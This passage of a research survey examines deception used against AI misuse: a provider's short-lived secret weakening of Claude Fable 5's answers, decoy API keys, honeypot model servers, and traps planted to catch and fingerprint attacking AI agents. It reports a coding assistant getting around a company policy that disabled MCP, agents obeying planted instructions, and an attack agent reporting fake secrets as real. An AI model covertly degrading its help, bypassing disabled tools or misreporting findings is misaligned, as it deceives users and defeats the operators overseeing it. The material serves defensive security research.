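All three systems replace forbidden help with a fake success, whereas Fable 5 was supposed to give real but weaker help. The experiments therefore support the general argument for secrecy but don't show that Anthropic's version would have worked. Soosahabi and Namsani also exclude attackers who can easily check each result directly. A company building a language model can often do that, for example by running the code it receives and measuring how fast training runs.

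But to recognise a weakened answer, the company would need to know how good a full-strength one would be. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expected Chinese developers to work this out within hours. Another doubted it, because those developers would never have seen the model's unrestricted work on AI research. Opening a second account could expose a decoy model reserved for suspicious customers, but it might not help here, since Fable 5's safeguard seems to have depended mainly on the subject of the request.

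The provider may also find it difficult to weaken a model discreetly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which users might well have noticed.

### Mistakes that users cannot report

Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that misleading replies reach the same innocent people that refusals would. They did not study the effect on ordinary users, but suggest that clear refusals may still be necessary when a person reads the answer.

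The other two experiments give little reassurance. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct did not affect two models' scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. But ProAct only acts after a refusal, and models rarely refuse the ordinary tasks in such a test. When a model wrongly refused a harmless question, ProAct would give the user a fake answer instead. *HoneyTrap*'s main results include quality scores for 100 harmless conversations with the defence on, but none for the same models without it. The system also took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange. Its designers intended the delay to slow attackers, but it would also annoy other users.

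A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or try another model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that such complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, and that hiding the safeguard would remove both this information and much of the pressure to improve. Anthropic could still have had staff review a sample of flagged requests, but the reviewers often could not have told a student's project from a competitor's, and a complaint from the user might have shown which it was.

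Users are unlikely to notice weakened answers on their own. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one commenter was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

Hidden weakening also makes people doubt answers that nobody has weakened. AI safety researchers often train and modify language models, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that several of them could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also mentions the worry that customers had paid full price for deliberately poor answers. These problems affect everyone who works near the restricted subject, who account for far more than 0.03%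 of traffic.

The same essay discusses why Anthropic didn't use hidden weakening against hackers, if it is so much harder to get around. Fable 5 could have pretended to search a program for security flaws and reported only trivial ones. But a company checking its own software might have received the same report and concluded that the software was safe.

### Why 0.03% is not the false-positive rate

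The 0.03% estimate is a trigger rate, the share of all requests that the safeguard would affect. It includes both requests that Anthropic meant to target and those the safeguard would affect by mistake. About 3,000 of every 10 million requests would get weaker answers, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of those would come from people building frontier models.

| Correctly weakened | Wrongly weakened | False-positive rate | Precision |
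|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 300 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.015% | 50% |
| 30 | 2,970 | 0.03% | 1% |

All three rows are consistent with Anthropic's figure. The trigger rate limits the false-positive rate across all traffic to about 0.03%, but the mistakes would not be spread evenly. If AI researchers sent 1% of all requests and received all the wrongly weakened answers in the bottom row, about 3% of their harmless requests would be affected.

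How often the visible safeguards activate can depend greatly on what people are doing. They activated in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of realistic programming tasks. Taking the test is not an attack, although some of the tasks may involve techniques that the classifiers are supposed to block. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the test, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards.

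Anthropic made its 0.03% estimate at launch and has not published a false-positive rate for the hidden safeguard.

### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics including AI researchers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee. Some objected to the restriction itself, and others mainly to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors build frontier models but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

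By 10 June Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic changed the system card the next day. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. By default, programs that use the API get a refusal with a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

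The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Willison reproduces a longer statement explaining why in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with "very few false positives".

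Suppose a classifier flags only requests that mention training a frontier model. If the refusals are visible, a competitor will soon learn to leave those words out. The provider then has to flag similar requests that don't mention the purpose, and many of these will come from students and academics. If the competitor can't tell which requests the classifier flags, the provider can keep the narrower rule for longer. The revised system card says that Anthropic put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and that it would improve precision afterwards.

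One advantage of secrecy is that a hidden safeguard might wrongly affect fewer people, though each of them would be worse off for not knowing. Anthropic has not published figures for either version, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the difference was. It also hasn't reported whether the hidden version hindered any competitors in the roughly two days it operated.

### Weakened answers when nobody is reading

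Unlike the attack programs in these experiments, malware such as LameHug doesn't search for a better prompt, so only its developer could learn from a refusal. The developer might take longer to notice a plausible bad answer than a refusal, particularly if nobody reads the model's replies.

How long the delay lasts depends on whether the program or its developer can test the answer. HonestCue compiles the code it receives, so it would fail immediately if the code had an obvious error. It would have more trouble detecting code that compiled and ran but downloaded nothing useful. A weakly disguised version of PromptFlux would still run, but its developer was uploading new versions to VirusTotal and would probably have seen antivirus products catch them.

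A model's judgements are harder to test than its code. If the model behind New York University's ransomware prototype marked old newsletters as sensitive and missed the payroll records, the program would have no simple way to detect the mistake. An attacker might discover it only after reading the stolen files, or when the victim declined to pay.

Legitimate software also runs models' answers without anyone reading them. If a detector mistook a company's backup program for malware, the model might write a script that skipped most of the files, and the company might not find out until it needed the backup. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could at least read it and doubt it.

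Malware seems to be so rare that even a detector affecting only 0.03% of clients would mostly weaken innocent customers' answers. As with a decoy model, a provider could avoid most of these mistakes by acting only on exact prompts already found in malware. It could announce that policy without making other customers suspicious of every poor answer, because they would have little reason to send those prompts. The announcement would also warn malware developers, but they would still have to work out whether the provider had recognised their prompts, whereas a refusal would tell them immediately.

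## Decoy keys and decoy model servers

Most of the traps described so far are meant to catch a client that already has access to a model. A decoy key or a decoy server can catch someone earlier, while they are looking for access to steal. Security researchers have tried both on real attackers, although the decoy keys they tested were for Amazon's cloud service, not from an AI company.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They stole one victim's AI keys and used one of the keys for about three weeks against other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

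One of these suspects, who used the name frkoo, searched for keys on a much larger scale. He or she used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search them with TruffleHog, a free program that finds passwords and keys in files and can test whether they work. Working keys went straight to a Telegram group. A decoy key hidden in one of those apps might well have exposed the operation, because testing the key would have triggered an alert.

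### From planting the key to the alarm

A provider could generate a decoy key the same way it generates real ones and attach it to an account that no customer uses. It would then give the key to a company that wanted to plant it. If the company put a different key in each file, an alarm would show which file had leaked.

The company would put the key where thieves look. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) lists files that one thief's script requested from web servers, including the settings files of the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and Aider, and files named after OpenAI and Anthropic. A decoy on a public web server will mostly catch scripts like this one, which try every address they can find. An alarm from a decoy on a private machine is more serious because somebody has probably broken in.

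The key then has to work just well enough for the thief to try using it. hrbrmstr's decoys were Amazon credentials with a rule that denied every action. Amazon still answered one harmless type of request, which asked what account the credentials belonged to, and this made them look real. An AI provider could similarly return its usual list of models but reject any prompt with a message that the account had run out of credit.

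The provider would record the attempt, including any prompt, and alert the company. The company could then cancel any real keys stored in the same place and look for the break-in.

A decoy key could also detect some malware as it runs. If NIK C2 found a decoy while looking for the victim's OpenAI key, it would send the decoy to OpenAI, and the alarm would include the infected machine's address. But legitimate AI programs look for keys in the same place, so these decoys would suit only computers whose owners don't use such programs.

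### How soon thieves try a key

On 29 August 2026, one of hrbrmstr's honeypots gave 17 sets of decoy credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds, the machine began trying them on Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models. It tried 19 times to reach Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest text model, and Amazon refused every attempt. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also tried a decoy credential on Nova Micro ten seconds after obtaining it.

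In an earlier experiment, researchers at the security company Entro leaked working Amazon keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. These times aren't directly comparable with hrbrmstr's ten seconds because Entro started counting when it published the key, so they include the time it took somebody to find it.

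Some of Entro's visitors gathered information before trying to use a model. One checked the account's spending, and another made nine requests to see which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, but Entro had blocked these in advance. A provider that monitored only prompts would therefore miss the earliest sign of theft.

Neither experiment used keys issued by an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon credentials can give access to many services, so thieves may try them sooner than they would an AI company's keys. In hrbrmstr's test, another operator used stolen decoys to check how many emails the account could send. Still, the first operator's interest in AI settings files suggests that thieves would try an AI company's keys quickly too.

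A quick test may come from someone who only sells access. hrbrmstr suggests three possible reasons for the calls to Nova Micro: reselling access, using the model, and finding out what else the credentials could access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal trade in which people find exposed AI services, check that they work and resell the access. A decoy key that rejects the first prompt would detect the person checking it but would never reach a buyer. To find out who buys stolen keys, the provider would have to let the decoy keep working and risk helping with an attack.

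### Keys that a scanner can recognise

Thinkst, a security company, runs Canarytokens, a free service that creates decoy keys and other tripwires. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) sensibly argues that it doesn't matter if attackers can identify a decoy key, as long as they can't do so without alerting the defender.

Two years later, Thinkst's free Amazon keys failed that test. *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) explains that the public part of an Amazon key encodes the number of the account that issued it. TruffleHog's developers examined about 500 of the free decoys in public code on GitHub and found they came from only about half a dozen accounts. TruffleHog can now decode the account number in any Amazon key it finds and compare it with a list, without contacting Amazon. Documentation on docs.rs describes another scanner that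 uses the same method and skips the live test when it finds a decoy.

The method doesn't work on Thinkst's paid decoys or on those that a company hosts itself. Ayrey published it partly because attackers would probably have worked it out anyway, and partly because defenders also want to scan their own files without setting off alarms. The method could have let frkoo's search skip any free Amazon decoys in those 1.8 million apps.

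An AI provider could avoid this weakness because it controls both the keys and the accounts. If its keys don't reveal which account they belong to, attackers can't check them against a list of decoy accounts. Otherwise, the provider would need to spread its decoys over many ordinary-looking accounts.

The file containing a decoy key can also reveal that the key is fake, for example if it mentions "example.com" instead of the company's own systems. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tested software that tailors fake credentials to a particular organisation. Simulated scanners had a 13% chance of flagging these on average, compared with 39% for generic ones. This is weak evidence, since Weinberg compared only 32 decoys of each kind and used no real scanners. Weinberg also reports 100% "human acceptance", but calculated this figure with a formula, without human participants.

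Attackers can avoid decoy keys by getting model access without stealing keys. Fishbein found that OpenRouter allows 50 free requests a day without a deposit, and that Pollinations.ai answers basic requests without a key. Other attackers buy access from a reseller. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, examined a reseller called Poison Claude that had 881 users. The reseller said it got its cheap access from accounts with promotional credit, so a decoy key would not have caught its customers.

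### A false model server

Some people look for an unprotected server instead of a key. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It doesn't require a password by default, so anyone who can reach it over the internet can use it. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 exposed copies.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) describe Ollure, a honeypot they built to imitate such a server without running an AI model. The simpler of its two versions gives fixed replies. The other remembers each visitor until half an hour has passed without a request, and uses text patterns to answer easy prompts, such as sums or requests to repeat a word. Both pause before replying because a real model would be slower. For instance, if a visitor asks for a model that isn't loaded, Ollure waits more than 50 seconds.

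The researchers ran two copies of each version, one in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and one on a university network. In 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four honeypots received 290,887 requests from 2,793 network addresses.

| What the visitor asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The software version or information about the models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| The answer to a sum | 31,703 | 10.9% |
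| Other requests to use a model | 24,360 | 8.4% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The total number of requests is a poor measure of how many people were interested. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single honeypot, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent two or three requests to each honeypot it visited.

### Scanners, free riders and attackers

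Most of Ollure's visitors behaved like scanners, programs that look for servers and record what is running on them. The arithmetic questions were probably part of this scanning, because asking something like 7 times 8 takes almost no effort and the answer shows whether a model is really there.

Free riders want to use the model without paying for it. About 9,600 of Ollure's requests named models that Ollama can reach through a hosted service, which could have cost a real owner money. But few visitors gave Ollure real work. Only 51 prompts asked for code, and some of those were tests too. A free rider who wanted useful answers would soon have noticed that Ollure couldn't give any.

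The clearest attacks were attempts to take over the server or steal from it. Some visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency, and 55 download requests contained the locations of private files such as passwords and cloud keys. Others tried to create models that would output pleas for Bitcoin. At most 78 addresses, less than 3% of the total, sent requests to download, create, upload or delete a model. Some of those may have been harmless, because more than half of the download requests used names that looked like tests.

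Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use Ollure to attack someone else. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that in March 2026 three operators tried to use Zenity's decoys as the model behind hacking or reverse-engineering tools. One sent a 140,000-character prompt with the instructions for Strix, an autonomous program that tests websites for weaknesses, and targeted a French auction site. Zenity says its sensors blocked the attempt. Another operator sent definitions for 150 hacking tools but named no target.

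These requests revealed far more than a sum would, because the server keeps no memory between requests and an AI agent has to resend its instructions, its tools and the conversation every time. The third operator's software also sent a GitHub username, which Zenity traced to an account that probably belonged to the operator. A commercial provider could search its own records for the instructions that such a decoy collects. A match would not prove a crime, since security testers use Strix legitimately.

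All three groups may begin with the same message. Zenity says that attackers usually send a short greeting to check that a server answers. In *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by the security company GreyNoise, the most common prompt was "hi". GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, and 80,469 came from two addresses over eleven days. It judged that a professional attacker was behind those two because the addresses had a long record of attacking other software. The prompts alone could have come from anyone; one, for example, asked how many states there are in the United States.

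A more realistic decoy might keep attackers talking for longer, but it could also help them. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* warns that attackers can turn an overly permissive decoy against other people, and that its owner learns very little from an overly rigid one. Ollure's scripted replies were safe because they were not permissive, which may also explain why it saw no attacks on third parties.

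A decoy server can also hand out decoy keys. *Building Honey-AI, Part 1*, by the security-testing company Cobalt, describes a honeypot that records who received each fake key and raises a stronger alarm if someone tries to use the key on it. This separates visitors who only looked at a file containing a key from those who tried to use the key. Cobalt reports no results, and the honeypot can't detect attempts to use the keys elsewhere. If an AI provider supplied the keys, it could also report attempts to use them on its real service.

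### A fake tool server with two settings

In June 2026 Thinkst released a decoy for AI agents that lets its owner choose what counts as suspicious. Agents can use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to servers that offer tools. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* describes the decoy, a fake MCP server whose tools seem to provide passwords and keys for other systems. An agent finds the server's address in a settings file, connects, asks for a list of tools and may then use one.

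The owner can set the alarm to go off when an agent connects or only when it tries to use a tool. Thinkst recommends the alarm on connection for organisations that don't use MCP, since nothing there should be connecting. Where employees do use MCP, it recommends the alarm on tool use only, with the decoy entry disabled.

Alerting only when an agent uses a tool should cause fewer false alarms, but it misses an intruder who connects, reads the list of tools and leaves. Neither setting detects someone who reads the configuration file without contacting the server. Thinkst doesn't say how many intruders or employees each setting would flag.

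Disabling MCP does not always prevent alarms either. Thinkst tested a coding assistant in an editor where company policy had switched MCP off. The assistant read the settings file, wrote its own commands to contact the server and listed the tools. When the user asked it to use one, it did, which set off the alarm. Thinkst presents this as a bonus, because a company might want to know that an assistant is getting around its rules. But an honest employee could also set off the stricter alarm without realising that the tool was bait.

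### Who else sets them off

A company's own security team may be the most common source of false alarms from its decoy keys. When the scanning program TruffleHog finds a possible key that it doesn't recognise as a decoy, it may test the key, as a thief would. Thinkst Canary's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that Thinkst labels alerts that look like TruffleHog scans and lets customers silence similar ones. But frkoo also used TruffleHog, so a company that silenced those alerts could miss a thief. It would be safer to ignore only scheduled scans from the company's own machines.

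Other people look for exposed keys to warn the owners. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes one such project and notes that OpenAI accepts anonymous reports of leaked keys. A provider that issued decoys would have to handle reports about them without publicly revealing which keys were fake.

Decoy servers attract a wider range of innocent visitors. The search engines Shodan and Censys contact machines across the internet to list what they run, and researchers do the same. One of the two campaigns GreyNoise recorded tried to make its decoy servers contact outside addresses. GreyNoise thought this was probably the work of security researchers or people seeking rewards for finding flaws. Elzer and colleagues therefore don't treat every visit to Ollure as malicious, even though they never advertised it and it had no legitimate users.

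A decoy can attract real users. In August 2026 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, published a researcher's account of a decoy model server. According to Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026), scanners found the server, and somebody relabelled it with the names of popular models and added it to directories of free AI services. A coding assistant then sent it a genuine session. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that the session included the conversation so far, the user's working folders and output from the user's files. The researcher ended up with private data from a programmer who may have done nothing wrong and simply picked a free service from a list.

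## Whether attackers driven by AI models take the bait

Some of the programs that find decoy servers are AI agents. In an agent, a model chooses each step, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the step and returns the result. Unlike malware with fixed prompts, an agent can choose what to explore, so bait may attract it, but it may also recognise a trap. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests in which researchers built targets and had agents attack them. The researchers placed the decoys on these targets, not at an AI provider.

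### Eight suspects in eight million attempts

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one of the earliest traps for AI agents. Reworr and Volkov adapted an ordinary honeypot that imitates a poorly protected server and ran it at ten addresses on the open internet. They used two signals to tell agents apart from scripts and people.

One signal was a response to messages that the researchers hid in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands. One message mentioned a secret command that had to include the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would ignore this, but an agent reads the text and may obey it.

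A curious person might obey it too, so the researchers used response time as a second signal. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read the message and type an answer. Speed alone would not identify these agents, because most ordinary scripts are just as fast.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person who happened to respond to the planted text. By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million interactions. Fourteen visitors, from only seven network addresses, had responded to the planted text, and three of them had also responded fast enough to count as confirmed agents.

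These numbers probably understate how many agents attack servers. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, says that advanced agents may have gone undetected or may prefer more valuable targets. An agent could also wait before replying, but this would slow its attacks on large numbers of machines, and it would still count as a possible agent if it obeyed the text.

Newer models are also more suspicious of planted instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) ran five models 30 times against a server with an instruction for the agent to report which model it was. None gave its real name. In the 21 runs where nothing else had revealed the experiment, every agent recognised that the instruction was planted, and 12 concluded that the server was a trap. The agents still replied 27 times, mostly with blank replies or invented names, so the instruction could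 reveal that an AI was present, but it also warned the attacker.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) described 15 traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, most of which don't give the model instructions. They also released a tool, CHeaT, that plants the traps in a company's files and services. One trap is a honeytoken containing unusual characters that people and models copy differently, so a login attempt shows whether a person or a model read it. Others exploit agents' habits, such as following one lead until it runs out and preferring weaknesses that resemble textbook examples.

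The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the tests, but the test rules favored the defender because no human could step in when an agent got stuck. Some techniques also trick the agent into running the defender's code on the attacker's machine. That raises the same legal problem as planting commands in a reply to LameHug, particularly if the attacker has hijacked the machine from somebody else.

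### Spotting a trap and attacking it anyway

The largest comparison of AI models with people uses a questionnaire instead of a real attack. *Honeyquest* (2024) was designed to measure how tempting a decoy is without building a working system. Participants see text such as a list of files or a web server's log, and mark the lines they would attack and the lines they think are traps.

Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave 174 of these questions to 21 models from ten providers. They recorded 10,962 decisions, which works out at exactly three per model for each question. They compared the results with those of 47 people in the original study, whom the company describes as red-teamers, meaning people who attack systems to test them. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's white paper on the study, gives these figures:

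| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted trap | 78.5% | 37% |
| Identified the real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |
| Effect of decoys on attacks against real weaknesses | No significant effect | 22% fewer |

The models took the bait at rates from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recognising a trap often did not stop a model from attacking it. When models wrote in their reasoning that something looked like a trap, they still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98% of the traps and attacked 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and attacked 68%.

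The white paper concludes that AI attackers are much easier to deceive than people. But the models attacked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, which suggests that they marked roughly three-quarters of whatever looked promising. Because they were less selective than people, they would seem easier to deceive even if they were no worse at telling traps from real weaknesses.

Marking a suspicious line also had no consequences, since no model lost access for touching a trap. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt, without tools or memory. In a real attack, an agent might become more careful after losing access, or its operator might tell it to avoid anything suspicious.

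The findings still suggest that defenders should choose different bait for agents than for people. People often distrust a file called "passwords.txt" because it seems too good to be true, but the models took such obvious bait 83% to 100% of the time. Bowen and colleagues suspected that how believable bait is matters less than how easy it is to find, and the questionnaire supports this for AI attackers.

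Warning AI agents about decoys may hinder them, as it did the human testers in the Tularosa Study. hrbrmstr reports that the security company Tracebit repeated that experiment with AI attackers and found that a warning sharply reduced their success. This effect did not appear in the questionnaire, and nobody has established why.

Instructions can also make agents much better at recognising decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an agent that identified honeypots 19% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 97% with a prompt listing clues to look for. These were open-source honeypots, whose peculiarities anyone can study, so the agent might do worse against a decoy that a company built for itself. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) studies agents that consider the chance of a decoy when choosing what to attack. An agent that skips every suspicious machine will also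 skip some real ones, which helps the defender.

### Fixing the weakness or planting a decoy

Decoys could do more than raise an alarm if they kept agents away from real targets. In *Perry* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials on a network without decoys, and in none of the ten trials with each of three decoy arrangements. Two thefts are too few to show much. But about 90% of the agent's commands went to decoys, which suggests that the decoys did divert it, in contrast with the questionnaire results. Tracebit (2026) also argues that decoys can waste agents' time and divert them from their targets.

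A network with decoys may be safer than an undefended one, but the defender could have spent that effort fixing the weakness instead. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared the two approaches on an imitation records service, whose debugging page leaked a key that anyone could use to export the records.

In a preliminary test by Ghifiardi, an agent running on a small local model ignored every decoy. The decoys were an old-looking internal service and a backup file containing a fake key. The agent found the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, so it had no reason to look elsewhere. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each kind of decoy, so the test shows that an agent can ignore decoys but not how often this happens.

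The main experiment put the bait where the agent would look. It used a small version of the model Qwen, with 20 sessions in each condition:

| What the debugging page returned | Agent exported the records | System cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key was enough to prevent every theft. Putting a fake key in its place also identified the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the fake key and then tried a different credential.

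Ghifiardi concludes that decoys mainly detect attacks, while fixing weaknesses prevents them. But the experiment could not have shown decoys preventing more attacks, because the success rate was already zero once the leak was gone. On a real network with other, undiscovered weaknesses, cutting off an agent early might stop it from reaching one. The agent also knew in advance which pages to check, which helps explain why it so rarely missed the bait.

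Another of Ghifiardi's tests, which involved no AI model, shows how an alarm could prevent theft. An attacking program had a valid key and could export records until it logged in to a decoy service. The system then blocked the program and refused its next export within about 0.3 seconds of the login. A legitimate program went on to complete all 100 of its requests.

A further experiment showed that legitimate agents can also take the bait. Several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the same service. The legitimate agent already had the correct key, but it visited the debugging page, found the fake key, used it instead and lost access. This happened in one run with a small model. In another run, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. The coding assistant in Thinkst's test of a fake tool server behaved similarly.

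Even occasional mistakes of this kind could outnumber the real alarms, because honest agents are far more common. Ghifiardi recommends treating an agent's use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and choosing a reversible response, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

If a company can't fix a weakness in time, it could let the attack succeed against a copy of the application. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) applies this old idea, called a shadow honeypot, to AI attackers. Before an attack, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 study a web application's code, predict where attackers will target it, and design fake pages, keys and hints. This typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application.

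During an attack, a router monitors each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake key, opens a fake page, or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

The researchers tested this on web applications with known security flaws, without telling the attackers what the flaws were. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack program that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the experiments. ARTEX was released in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

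| Attacker and applications | Real application compromised, no decoys | Real application compromised, with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 applications | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 |

The researchers developed the defence using Claude's attacks on those 40 applications, so the last row is the fairest test. In the middle row, nine of the 40 ARTEX attempts with decoys produced no valid result, but none of the invalid attempts that ran compromised the application.

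With decoys in place, ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but against the copy. ARTEX broke into the copy on 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually identified ARTEX within about six requests. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, the router identified ARTEX because it attacked a predicted weak point, and in the other 23 because it had touched bait. Roh and colleagues did not test an ordinary firewall that blocked the same requests, which might have protected the applications just as well.

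A planted secret could also mislead the person who reads the agent's report. Of 120 tasks with decoys, including those with a more elaborate version of the defence, ARTEX reported a fake secret as real in 30. In 20 of these, it had not broken into anything, so the bait was its only evidence. In five, ARTEX identified another item as a decoy in the same report. Once, it correctly dismissed an administrator's password as a decoy because it didn't work, then reported a fake key from the same file as real.

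Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 attempts, although it attacked 73% of the traps in the questionnaire. A trap can raise an alarm when an attacker sets it off, even if the attacker doesn't believe what it contains. The two attackers may have behaved differently partly because of their instructions. The researchers told both to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts, but gave Claude examples and asked it to note any decoys.

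To check for false alarms, Roh and colleagues sent a harmless program through the applications after each attack. In 117 checks, the router never moved it to the copy. But the program only followed links, and didn't log in, search or upload anything. The router also had no way to return an innocent visitor to the real application. The experiment didn't test whether the router could recognise an attacker who changed network address, because every attack arrived through its own dedicated connection.

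### Working out which model is attacking

A trap can also collect evidence about what kind of agent triggered it. The victim sees only the requests and commands that reach its machine, not the prompt or the model's reasoning. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services that make an agent reveal more about itself while it pursues its own goal.

One decoy appears to hold passwords and keys for electricity substations. To open a session, an agent must state which model it runs on. To get the keys, it must then write a few short texts, such as an entry for an operator's log. These requirements look like those of an ordinary business system, so the agent has a reason to comply.

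Many agents first gave a false name, often that of an older model. Of the 15 models tested, 13 gave the name of a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. Pasquini and colleagues therefore accepted the first plausible name that was not on a list of common false answers. This method identified the model correctly in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy.

If an agent gives no usable name, its writing style can help. The system breaks its texts into strings of two to five characters, gives more weight to strings that are unusual, and averages the results into a list of numbers, f. It has a similar list, T_m, for each known model m. After subtracting the overall average, μ, it chooses the model with the highest value of

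cos(f − μ, T_m − μ).

The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern, and lower the more they differ. By itself, this comparison identified the right model 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Combining names and style raised accuracy to 90–92%, even with a harness or type of task that was new to the system.

The researchers used a separate decoy to identify the harness:

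- **Hidden passwords.** Some harnesses shorten passwords and keys before the model sees them. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened key, the form of the key can reveal which harness shortened it.
- **Time limits.** The decoy waits 150 seconds before answering a request, and records whether and when the harness gives up.
- **Order of requests.** Some harnesses send several requests at once, while others wait for each answer.

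The method identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. About half of the correct answers relied on clues that the model's choices could also have produced. One harness, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the harness's effects from the model's.

An attacker can tell the agent to lie about its name. When Pasquini and colleagues did this with six models, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Identifying the model by its writing style still worked 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction. They suggest trusting a declared name only if the system has writing samples for that model, which raised the accuracy of the two methods combined to 79%. But the false names in the test all belonged to models without samples. An attacker could instead use the name of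 a model that the system has samples for, so checking whether the name and the writing style agree would be safer.

Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that traces in network traffic and browsers distinguished every web agent tested from people and from the other agents. Measures meant to hide the agents often made them easier to detect.

In a small deployment on the internet, the decoys in *Say Shibboleth* recorded one real attack attempt by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The paper's tests had included neither the model nor the harness. Pasquini and colleagues describe such finds as sparse so far.

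### What a provider could do with a victim's report

If an agent attacks one of these decoys, the company that owns the decoy can use the agent's likely model to narrow down which AI providers to contact to stop the attacker. Only Anthropic and a few cloud companies could have run a closed model such as Claude, but dozens of hosting companies could have run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, and the attacker could also have run it without a provider.

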